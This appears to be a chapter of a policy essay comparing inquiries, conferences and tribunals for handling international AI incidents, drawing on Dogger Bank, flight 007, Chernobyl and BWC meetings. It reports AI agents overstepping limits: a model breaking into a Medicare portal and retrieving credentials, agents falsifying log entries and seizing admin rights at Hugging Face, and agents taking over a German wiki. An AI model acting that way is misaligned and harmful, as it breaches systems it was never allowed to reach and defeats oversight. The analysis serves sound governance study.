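On the night of 21–22 October 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, a Russian fleet sailing from the Baltic to the Far East fired on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. The Russians had mistaken the trawlers for Japanese torpedo boats. They sank one trawler, killed two fishermen and wounded six others. People in Britain talked of war, and France suggested an international commission of inquiry.

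Governments had created that procedure in the *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, adopted at The Hague in 1899. They recommended it only for disagreements about facts that involved "neither honour nor vital interests". The two sides had to agree on the facts to examine, and both had the right to a hearing. They promised to supply evidence "as fully as they may think possible", which in practice let either side withhold what it liked. The commissioners' report could only state facts. It had "in no way the character of an Arbitral Award", and each government was free to decide how to respond.

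Britain and Russia used the procedure for a dispute that plainly involved honor, and they also asked the commissioners to determine responsibility and the degree of blame, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*. Five admirals sat on the commission, one each from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. The last three states had no part in the shooting, but France had good reasons to want the dispute settled quietly, since it was Russia's ally and had settled its colonial quarrels with Britain that April.

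The American ambassador in London, Choate (1905), in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, sent Washington a translation of the report. The admirals had pieced together the night from the testimony of both sides and from ships that had seen parts of it:

- A Russian transport that had fallen behind the fleet had fired on a Swedish vessel and other ships, then signaled that torpedo boats were attacking it. The signal put the admiral on alert for an attack at about one in the morning.
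- Another division of the Russian fleet had come across the same trawlers shortly before, turned a searchlight on them and sailed on, having seen that they were harmless.
- Several Russian shells had hit the fleet's own cruiser *Aurora*. The commissioners thought that the flagship might have mistaken it for an enemy and aimed its first shots at it.

The majority concluded that there had been no torpedo boats nearby and that the Russian admiral had no justification for opening fire. The Russian commissioner disagreed and remained convinced that hostile vessels had provoked the firing. But all five commissioners agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile and that the admiral had tried to stop his ships from firing on boats they recognized as trawlers. They lacked the information to explain why the ships had kept firing to port. They closed by declaring that their findings did not discredit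 the admiral's military qualities or humanity, a courtesy that must have made the report easier to accept in St. Petersburg.

Russia accepted the report and paid about $300,000, though it had offered to compensate the victims before the report came out. Its agents made the offer in their closing submissions while still denying that the admiral was responsible, according to a press cable of 14 February, *North Sea Commission*. The commission probably helped more by giving both governments time. In the four months between the shooting and the report, they could tell angry citizens that admirals were investigating.

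Governments have rarely repeated this kind of inquiry. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists five reports, the last from 1962. Both sides had to consent to each inquiry, so these cases are poor evidence of what would happen if a government had something to hide.

### Flight 007, with and without the recorders

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. President Reagan called it a terrorist act, while the Soviet government said the airliner had been on a spy mission for the United States.

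The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, published its report that December. Without the flight recorders, it could offer only three scenarios in which a navigational error had taken the aircraft off course. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission found it difficult to endorse them, because each left something unexplained.

About a year later the journalist Murray Sayle reviewed the evidence in The New York Review of Books. He noticed that a plane leaving Anchorage on a constant compass heading of 246 degrees would arrive roughly where flight 007 had come down, and that 246 degrees was the first heading on its assigned route. The crew could have left the autopilot in the wrong mode. British records showed that crews over the North Atlantic had made this mistake five times since 1975. Sayle's explanation was almost certainly right, but he could not prove it,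 and conspiracy theories flourished, helped by American secrecy. A court order in the victims' lawsuits prevented aviation officials from discussing the flight, and the US government would not describe its intelligence operation in the area that night.

The Soviet Union had located the missing evidence, the voice recorder, by October 1983, before ICAO reported, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*. The newspaper *Izvestia* uncovered this only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and President Yeltsin released a transcript in October 1992. That December, ICAO's Council voted to complete its investigation and asked for the original tapes, according to its minutes, *C-MIN 137/15*. Russia handed them over in January 1993.

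A small team then visited the United States, South Korea, Japan and Russia, where it met three of the divers who had searched for the recorders. French laboratories helped read the recorders, and a Canadian laboratory read the Soviet military tapes, so no country in the dispute had to vouch for the equipment. ICAO reviewed the findings with the four governments before finishing the report. It also had the flight reproduced in a simulator, as South Korea had suggested.

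The flight recorder showed a constant heading of about 245 degrees from soon after takeoff until the missile struck, so steady that only the autopilot could have held it. That supported the first of the 1983 scenarios, and ICAO found no sign that the crew knew they were off course. The Soviet tapes showed that commanders had assumed the airliner was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane, had mistaken a routine climb for an evasive maneuver, and had not tried to reach the crew by radio. The fighter had flashed its lights and fired its cannon as a warning, but the investigators could not tell how far it was from the airliner, so they could not say whether anyone in the cockpit could have noticed.

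| Inquiry | Who set the questions | Main evidence missing | From mandate to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904–05 | Britain and Russia | Why the ships kept firing to port | 93 days |
| Flight 007, 1983 | ICAO Council | Flight recorders | 77 days |
| Flight 007, 1992–93 | ICAO Council | The fighter's position when it gave warnings | 178 days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | METR, Redwood and OpenAI | The main model; events after 13 July | 28 days, from the first visit |

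Access let ICAO's investigators choose among the existing theories and gave the governments a set of facts that they would all accept. The United States, Russia, Japan and South Korea accepted the factual and analytical parts of the 1993 report. Russia and South Korea still disputed some of its conclusions, for different reasons, according to UKREP ICAO Montreal's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing 747* (1993), a British diplomatic telegram. The Council therefore released the report without endorsing it. An AI forum could do the same, publishing facts that both sides accept even if they disagree about what the facts mean.

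The 1983 inquiry was also useful. After it, governments amended the rules on intercepting civil aircraft, which they could do without knowing exactly how flight 007 had gone astray. But the flight recorders became available only because the Soviet Union, which had hidden them, no longer existed, and a forum cannot plan on a similar collapse.

### Secrets, dangerous details and tampering

On-site reading protects some trade secrets, because investigators see the original files at the company and take away only what both sides have agreed to release. But the investigators also depend on the company's equipment. METR's team could get through its transcripts only because OpenAI let it run OpenAI's own model at high speed. Using another developer's model would have meant sending the transcripts off site, which on-site reading is meant to avoid. A forum could instead install its own machines at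 the site, loaded with an open-weight model.

Redaction protects secrets and keeps attack methods from people who might misuse them. METR opened its report by stating that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Any forum could easily include a similar statement. B could use it to learn whether something important is missing, though B would still have to trust whoever wrote it. B would have more reason to trust it if its own nominee had read the full report and signed the statement.

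State secrets are harder to obtain because no company can open State A's intelligence files. A panel can do little more than ask to see them and record a refusal.

The usual protection against tampering is a hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if even one character of the file does. A developer could send hashes of its logs to the convening body every hour, and investigators could later check that the logs still matched. A match would show only that nobody had changed a log since it was hashed. In July some agents falsified entries as they went along, so the hashes would have matched the false logs. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board, but could not be certain.

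Separate copies are a better safeguard. ICAO's team compared the Soviet tapes and the flight recorders with tapes from American and Japanese air traffic controllers, and a forger would have had to match them all. B's hospitals have records of this kind. But if B hands them over first, A can alter the company's logs to fit. A convening body could prevent this by having both sides deposit hashes of their records before either shares the records themselves. A hash of a large log reveals nothing useful about its contents, but once the body has both hashes, neither side can rewrite its records to match the other's.

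## Conferences that discuss an incident without judging it

Suppose investigators have compared the hospitals' records with the company's logs and written a report. A, B, C and D still need to question it, say where they disagree and decide what to change. They could do this at a non-arbitration conference, where they would give their accounts, question one another and record where they agree and disagree, without deciding liability or awarding damages.

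| Procedure | Who runs it | What the parties leave with | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | A chair | A record of the accounts, perhaps with recommendations | No |
| Mediation | A go-between, who may meet each side alone | A settlement, if both sides want one | Only if they sign it as a contract or treaty |
| Inquiry | Investigators | Findings of fact | Usually not |
| Arbitration | Arbitrators, whom the parties usually help choose | An award, often of money | Yes, because the parties agreed to that in advance |
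| Court | Judges | A judgment | Yes, though an international court generally needs the consent of the states involved |

The labels are looser in practice. The Dogger Bank commission of 1904–05 was an inquiry, but its admirals also gave an opinion on blame.

### From request to follow-up

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, has an unusually detailed procedure for a conference of this kind. Article V obliges members to consult one another about any problem with the treaty. Members later agreed that any of them could demand a formal consultative meeting, and they have held two, at Cuba's request in 1997 and at Russia's in 2022, according to UN Geneva. The procedure has seven steps, and an AI forum would need to settle the same ones.

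1. *Request.* A member applies to Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, which look after the treaty's paperwork. Having three of them meant that Cuba could accuse the United States without asking Washington to call the meeting.
2. *Invitation.* Every member may come. The members hold an informal meeting within 30 days to settle the arrangements, and the conference opens within 60. That is far too slow for containment but reasonable for a discussion, since the full reports on the Hugging Face breach took six weeks.
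3. *Chair.* The treaty has no rule for choosing one. Both times the job went to the country that had chaired the members' last review conference, an informal argument that helped them avoid a deadlock.
4. *Confidentiality and later use.* The 2022 meeting was private, with no broadcast and no summary records, although members could publish their own papers. Privacy does not stop a participant from using what it has heard. A company would worry that its explanation on Monday might be evidence against it on Friday. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's own accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, and members of an AI forum could protect conference statements in a similar way. The protection should not cover the underlying logs, or a company could put evidence beyond a court's reach by presenting it at the conference.
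5. *Sessions.* In 1997 Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to argue their case and then made one further statement. The 2022 timetable allowed two days for the accusation and the replies, and a third for everyone else.
6. *Closing document.* The participants can negotiate a text, or they can leave the writing to the chair or to a group of experts. If they negotiate it by consensus, each of them has a veto.
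7. *Follow-up.* In 1997 members had a month to send in written comments, and the chair had until the end of the year to report on them.

### Chernobyl in Vienna, 1986

On 9 May 1986, two weeks after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the Soviet government told Hans Blix, head of the IAEA, that it was willing to share information. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) states that the agency's board then called a meeting of nuclear safety experts for 25–29 August. About 500 experts from more than 50 countries came to hear a Soviet delegation of 28, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Scrap Atomic Energy Plans*. Rudolf Rometsch, a Swiss nuclear scientist and former deputy director general of the agency, chaired the meeting.

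According to *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident*, notes by a British delegate (Gittus, 1986), Blix said at the opening that nobody would have to endorse any resolutions. Rometsch set three aims: to understand the lessons of Chernobyl, to apply them at home where relevant, and to help countries work together on nuclear safety. The experts could pursue all three without deciding who was at fault.

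The Soviet scientists explained that the operators had been testing whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could supply electricity until the emergency diesel generators started. To run the test, the operators had held the reactor at low power, withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems. In that state, more steam in the cooling water strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. The Soviet scientists calculated that power reached 100 times its normal level within four seconds.

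The foreign experts responded with hundreds of written questions. Over the following week the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the IAEA, wrote a report with help from several of the Soviet scientists. It called for better training, outside audits and a "safety culture" at every nuclear plant, and listed ten issues for further study. The Soviet side said it had already begun adding emergency rods to its other reactors of the same type and limiting how far operators could withdraw the control rods.

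On 26 September governments adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and the other on assistance after them. The Vienna meeting may have made the conventions easier to sign, but it did not produce them. Blix had told the delegates on the first morning that the agency had already worked out schemes for notification and emergency response, to be adopted in September.

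The experts also received an incomplete account. On 3 July the head of the Soviet investigation had told the country's leaders that operators' mistakes were the main cause but that the reactor's design had serious flaws, according to a working record, the Soviet Politburo's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986). Savranskaya's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2020) notes that he also called reactors of this type potentially dangerous in that session. The delegation in Vienna admitted some design faults but heavily blamed the staff, and its leader, Valery Legasov, said at the close that a similar accident was "not possible anywhere in the world", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl ‘Not Possible,’ Soviets Assert*.

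Six years later the advisory group had to revise its findings. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) describes a fault in the control rods, which operators insert to stop the reaction. When a fully withdrawn rod moved back in, it pushed water out of its channel, which briefly strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. Engineers starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania, had noticed the effect in 1983. The advisory group conceded that in 1986 it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives.

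Western nuclear experts endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error because they had to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen at home, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The participants may therefore have settled on an account that suited them all. The 1986 report did at least describe its conclusions as provisional, which made them easier to correct.

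### Cuba's insects, 1997

In December 1996 Cuban officials found a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, in the province of Matanzas. They suspected that an American aircraft had released it while crossing the island on 21 October, on an authorized flight to join an anti-drug operation in Colombia. The crew of a Cuban airliner had seen the aircraft releasing something. The United States replied that the pilot had noticed the airliner below him and used his smoke generator to mark his position. Cuba rejected this explanation and on 30 June 1997 asked Russia to call a consultative meeting.

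Representatives of 81 member states met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August under a British ambassador, Ian Soutar, according to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997). They heard both governments but could not agree on whether the matter was closed. Some thought the meeting had satisfied the duty to consult, while others thought there had not been time to resolve everything. Soutar told reporters that the aircraft had crossed Cuba and that the insects were there, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link, according to a news report kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

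About a dozen governments then sent written comments. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all the members that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. Cuba had asked for an investigation on the first day, but the United States had objected and the meeting had not acted on the request. Neither government asked for an independent genetic analysis of the insects, which might have shown where they came from. This probably did more to prevent an answer than the lack of time.

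Cuba did not take the accusation any further. According to an article from The Trench (2022), a research site run by the disarmament specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, the meeting therefore worked well as conflict management, even though it left the main question open. That seems fair, but Cuba may have dropped the matter for other reasons, such as having no better place to take it.

### Russia's accusations, 2022

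After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories there were doing military biological research. It raised the matter three times in the UN Security Council that spring. On 13 June it sent the United States written questions and demanded a reply within ten days. The United States answered that the attached documents were unreadable or nearly so, and asked for legible copies. Russia refused and on 29 June requested a consultative meeting.

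A Hungarian ambassador led the meeting, which delegates from 89 member states attended. It opened on 26 August, but most of the work took place from 5 to 9 September, when Russia presented its case, Ukraine and the United States replied, and 42 countries gave their views. In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, Zanders (2023) harshly criticizes Russia's conduct. The Americans and Ukrainians answered the questions they had received in advance, but the Russian delegation kept adding new ones. On the first day of the September sessions, other delegates discovered that the Russians were already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome. Zanders is not neutral, because he advised the Belgian and EU delegations at the treaty's meetings, but the working papers that members published support much of his account.

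The meeting's *Final report* says that the members reached no consensus on the outcome. They adopted the report by consensus, which was easy because it contained almost nothing but procedure. The US State Department nevertheless claimed success. Its spokesman's statement, *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022), says the US delegation exposed Russia's disinformation.

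Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November China and Russia voted in favor, Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The dispute continued at the treaty's review conference that winter, which ended without a final declaration.

### What made Vienna different

By August 1986 the Soviet Union had admitted the accident, so the experts in Vienna could ask how it had happened without first deciding whether it had happened or whose reactor it was. In Geneva, accepting almost any version of the facts meant taking a side on the charge. Most of the people in Vienna helped to run or regulate reactors and needed the details, while most of those in Geneva were diplomats who had no practical use for an answer.

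The closing documents also differed. A separate group of experts wrote the Vienna report, and the participants did not have to approve it. In Geneva the accuser and the accused both took part in the decision, and Zanders argues that this alone made a finding impossible. The rules for 2022 apparently allowed a vote by special majority after a 48-hour pause, but the conference would then have been judging the incident by majority vote.

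Three meetings are too few to tell these explanations apart, but the admission probably mattered most. A panel of experts in 2022 would still have needed access to laboratories in a war zone. The disarmament scholar Jozef Goldblat warned in 1972 that direct consultation under Article V would be unnecessary between friends and useless between countries at war. The Vienna meeting is a partial counterexample, because the Soviet Union and the West were adversaries and still had a productive week.

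In the constructed case, the company may admit that its model disabled the hospitals while A denies having ordered it. Participants at a meeting like the one in Vienna could discuss how the model got in and why nobody stopped it. Investigators would need to determine whether A gave an order, and a conference that took up that question without them would probably end as the Geneva meetings did.

### Does leaving out judgment help?

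Supporters of such conferences claim that the accused are more likely to attend, that they speak more freely, and that they can take part without conceding fault.

The claim about attendance has some support. The United States attended both Geneva meetings even though it was the accused. In 1997 some governments doubted that the treaty covered insects at all, and the Americans agreed to listen on the understanding that the meeting would not settle the point, as a court would have had to. By contrast, China refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and it rejected the award in 2016. But the United States could also block any conclusion it disliked, so it risked little by attending. A forum that gave its conferences more power to reach findings might lose some of the participants it most needed.

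The evidence on candor is weaker. The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite revealing Chernobyl hearings, nagging questions remain* noted at the time that Legasov made some unexpectedly frank remarks in Vienna. He said that after the explosion Moscow heard that the operators had the reactor under control, when it had already been destroyed. But the Kyiv Post reports two secondhand stories of omissions. In one, Legasov later told Soviet colleagues that he had not lied in Vienna but had not told the whole truth either. In the other, retold from a 1991 talk, the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson said that officials acting on Legasov's instructions had removed about six pages on fallout over Belarus from the Soviet report just before the meeting.

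The Vienna meeting had no power to impose a penalty, so fear of one does not explain these omissions. The Soviet government had other reactors of the same design to keep running and a reputation to protect. A promise not to judge an AI incident would remove one reason for silence, but a company would still worry about its customers and investors, and a government about its intelligence methods.

The third claim holds up best. Cuba and the United States both left Geneva with their positions intact and without having to back down in public. That is useful when the alternative is escalation, but it is also why the meeting settled so little.

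### Remedies, platforms and empty chairs

A conference gives the people harmed no remedy. Fallout from Chernobyl contaminated farms across much of Europe, and the Soviet Union never compensated the other countries affected. Victims of an AI incident could in principle sue after a conference, but they would have to begin a new case, perhaps years later and against a company in another country.

An accuser may also use the conference to publicize its accusations. Critics at Think Global Health warned that Russia's request risked tainting the treaty's procedure by turning it into a forum for political grievances. In August 2023, Russia was still arguing that its questions needed answers because the meeting had reached no consensus.

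Still, the 2022 meeting seems to have hurt Russia's case more than it helped. Russia had already made its case in the Security Council, a much more prominent forum. The Geneva meeting reached no judgment, but it showed how few governments Russia had persuaded, since only seven other countries joined its statement. Several of the Security Council members that abstained in November said that a government could not simply reuse evidence that had failed to convince another body.

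An AI forum could make this abuse harder by requiring questions in writing a few weeks ahead and limiting the session to them. New questions would go to a later session, so the accused could not face an endless list. The chair would have to enforce this rule even when governments are angry, which is a good reason to choose someone with technical standing as well as diplomatic experience.

Attendance is voluntary, and witnesses can refuse to answer even under a treaty that obliges its members to consult. If the company in A stayed away, B, C and D could still compare their own records and publish the questions they had wanted to ask. They would learn roughly what Hugging Face knew on 16 July, when it knew what the attacker had done but not who it belonged to.

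### Disputes between companies

JAMS, the dispute-resolution firm, makes a related argument about incidents between companies. It contends that lawsuits depend on a chain of cause and effect that a court can trace and a loss that money can mostly repair. After an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, a payment would do nothing to prevent the next one. A mediated settlement could include enforceable promises about how a company tests its models and whom it warns when those models reach someone else's systems. It could also give defenders access to AI tools during an attack, which Hugging Face lacked when commercial models refused to analyze the evidence.

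JAMS, which sells both mediation and arbitration, cites no AI incident in its essay that mediation has resolved. OpenAI and Hugging Face shared their evidence in July without a mediator. The point about future conduct is still good, but a settlement between two companies binds only those two, and a laboratory with the same fault in its tests may never hear of it. A conference could inform that laboratory, though without any power to require changes.

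The essay argues for mediation and gives no arguments for arbitration. But arbitration has an advantage when the companies are in different countries, because courts in more than 170 states will generally enforce a commercial arbitration award under a 1958 convention. Companies usually agree to arbitrate in a contract signed before a dispute arises, but they can also agree afterwards. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but a customer agreement may not cover a break-in by the customer's own agents.

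In political scientists' models, a mediator can sometimes prevent as many wars as an arbitrator, but that mediator is trying to get two sides to settle. When the people harmed want compensation and the company refuses to pay, someone must have the authority to decide the dispute.

### When a conference is enough

A conference suits an accident that the developer admits and that other developers could repeat. The Hugging Face breach met both conditions by the end of July 2026, once Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken out of tests. At a conference that autumn, the laboratories could have compared how their tests had failed, with an expert group to write the report and a date set for revising it.

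A disputed accusation should go to investigators first, and a conference can then discuss what they found. In 1997, that would have meant having a laboratory examine the insects before diplomats met in Geneva.

A tribunal is the better choice when the facts are mostly clear and the parties disagree about who owes what. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed in 1935 to let a tribunal decide the dispute. It awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938, on top of an earlier payment of $350,000, and in 1941 it set limits on how the smelter could operate. A binding ruling can therefore cover future conduct as well as past damage, but this one took six years and required Canada to be willing to answer for a private company.

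In the constructed case, C's hospitals may need both a conference to learn what failed and a tribunal to recover their losses. Before the conference opens, its members should agree that taking part does not waive anyone's right to sue, and that the time limits for suing pause while it meets. Otherwise the company could prolong the discussion until the hospitals' claims expired.

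## States and private developers as participants

If C's hospitals go to a tribunal for their losses, they have to name a defendant. The company in A built the model and has its logs. A's government can sign treaties, and B suspects it of giving the order. A forum's organizers face the same difficulty in deciding whom to invite, because the company and its home state know different things and can make different promises.

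| | Developers | States |
|---|---|---|
| What they know | What the model did, how they trained it, what else it reached | What happened on their own networks; what their spies report |
| What they can do | Stop a run, cancel keys, search logs | Compel companies, seize servers, conclude treaties, retaliate |
| What they can promise | Their own conduct, until the management changes its mind | Their own conduct, and their companies' conduct once they pass a law |
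| Whom they answer to | Owners, customers, and courts and regulators in several countries | Voters or a ruling party, and other states |
| What they fear from candor | Lawsuits, fines, lost customers, copied methods | Blame, exposed intelligence sources, looking unprepared at home |

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its earlier training and test runs for other break-ins. No government could have done this search, because none had the data. By early October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialized chips to go through roughly 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had warned over 100 organizations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

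States are better placed than companies to make lasting commitments because a treaty binds later governments. However, a company usually has to follow a treaty only once its home state has written it into law. Companies can change their own practices quickly, but they can also reverse those changes later.

### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model that lacked some of the usual safeguards was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the model turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance system. It found that it could send commands to the server through the public reporting page without an account or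 password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file.

The aftermath is unusually well documented because the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until 19 September.

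OpenAI took about 55 days after the break-in to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took nine to tell its own senior people, for a total of 93 days. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics.

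The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing for ministers repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later the company published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to the apology, the model had retrieved credentials. Services Australia was checking the email against its own logs.

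The government, too, was worried about publicity. On 18 September, one of the responsible minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would announce the breach. The agency's security chief later told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 24 September.

Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he now thought it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not written. He said staff had used a technical inbox because they saw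 the matter as technical, KBC reported in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By then OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about a newer break-in within 48 hours. It had also promised Australia a task force with independent experts, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review. It plans a law in 2027 that would require developers to report incidents, and a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It will also consider a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. OpenAI will probably face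 no penalty for what happened in June. HeadTopics reported that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

OpenAI dealt with Australia directly, outside any channel between governments. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The direct approach got the portal closed within a week, and a company can explain a server flaw better than a diplomat can. But Australia is a rich market and can expect a company to send an executive from California when asked, while a poorer country might get the email but no hearing.

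If a forum had kept a list of whom to call in each government, most of the nine days in Canberra could probably have been avoided, but not the first 55 days. A shared procedure might also save the companies work. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it was working on such incidents with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", and each of those agencies may want something different.

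### When a company's act counts as a state's

Australia never accused the United States of breaking into its portal, but in the constructed case B may well accuse A of a break-in. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on state responsibility, and courts now treat much of it as customary law. A state is responsible when an act counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. Lawyers call the first condition "attribution", meaning whose act it is in law, while investigators use the word for finding out who or what caused the incident.

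A private company's acts do not normally count as its home state's. Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility contain the main rules for deciding when an act counts as the state's.

| What investigators find in the constructed case | Is the attack A's act? |
|---|---|
| A's intelligence service ran the model | Yes (Article 4, on state organs) |
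| A law had given the company public powers, and it was using them | Yes (Article 5) |
| A told the company to disable the hospitals, or directed the operation | Yes (Article 8) |
| A funds the company or owns shares in it, but gave no order | No |
| A had no part in the attack, but afterwards adopted it as its own | Yes (Article 11) |
| A knew that the model was loose and did nothing | No, but A may answer for its own failure to act |

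A state is responsible for the actions of its organs even when they exceed their orders. If a state's intelligence service sent an AI model to copy files and the model shut down a hospital instead, the state would probably still be responsible. International courts have not yet ruled on an AI agent that did more than its operators asked, but it would be odd if a state could avoid responsibility by using software it could not control.

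Article 5 covers only private entities that exercise powers the state has given them. The usual example is a private security firm that guards prisoners. A developer that sells chatbots to ministries is not covered, because it has no such powers.

Most of the argument would be about Article 8. The International Court of Justice set a high bar for attribution in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the Contra rebels. The court held the United States responsible for financing, training and equipping the rebels, but not for their violations of the laws of war, because nobody had shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those violations happened. B would therefore need evidence of an order or of control over this particular attack. Contracts, subsidies and good relations with ministers would not be enough. An order to do something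 lawful would generally not be enough either if the model then attacked a hospital on its own.

The best-known example for Article 11 is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The court did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it did treat the occupation as Iran's act after Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to continue it. A would not adopt its company's conduct merely by defending the company or declining to apologize. It might do so if it refused to let anyone stop the model and used the outage to extract concessions from B. A forum's rules should allow a government to present its company's account without adopting the company's conduct. Otherwise, A's lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

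A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm that others caused. In 2007 the court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica, because nobody had proved that it directed the forces who did, but that it had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent it. States also have a more general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states. The court held this in a case about two British warships that hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946. It found that Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The law usually requires reasonable effort, so a state that tries and fails to prevent harm has not necessarily broken it.

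Governments disagree about how far a state's duty to prevent its territory from being used to harm other states applies to computer networks. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed a norm that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The norm is voluntary, and Britain has said there is not yet enough state practice to make it binding. It also fits AI accidents badly, because it covers "internationally wrongful acts", which strictly only a state or an international organization can commit.

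If the duty does apply, A's position depends on what it knew. Before July 2026, a government could plausibly have said it did not know that a test model might attack strangers. Once B's warning arrives, A knows about this particular attack, and so does D, whose servers are running the model. Both then have to do what they reasonably can. A cautious government might therefore prefer not to receive the warning. A forum could address this by treating a notice as received when it reaches the listed contact, whether or not anyone opens it.

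B also takes a legal risk. A state may respond to a breach with countermeasures, such as suspending a trade commitment, but only against the state responsible for the breach. If B suspends its commitments to A, and A turns out to have given no order and broken no duty, B has broken the law.

### Why companies keep quiet

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked OpenAI for the logs of the incidents it had disclosed in July. OpenAI answered on 31 August without the logs and pointed him to its published reports. In his follow-up letter, Casar called the answer insufficient and wrote that it revealed "significant security errors on the part of OpenAI". His use of the little OpenAI did disclose to criticize it further may make companies more reluctant to share information.

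Lawsuits and official investigations increase what a frontier developer stands to lose, and it faces regulators in many countries at once. It may also have other business with the government it is informing. Australia had refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law for training their models, so the companies and the government were already in dispute before the Medicare breach.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence, at least at first. OpenAI could describe the flaw in the Medicare portal without revealing how it trains models. Trade secrets become a stronger reason when investigators ask for transcripts and the training history.

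Competition law mostly affects what developers can tell one another. Rivals are unlikely to get into trouble for sharing an attacker's internet addresses, but they might appear to be restricting competition if they agree to delay their next models or tell each other what those models can do. A 2015 US law protects companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats, but Congress gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. Even when in force, the law is a doubtful defence for a joint decision to stop training.

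Companies can also decide that an event is not a security incident. OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about its agents' takeover of the German wiki, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, and later said it had not considered the activity a security incident. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company acknowledged some other cases, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public.

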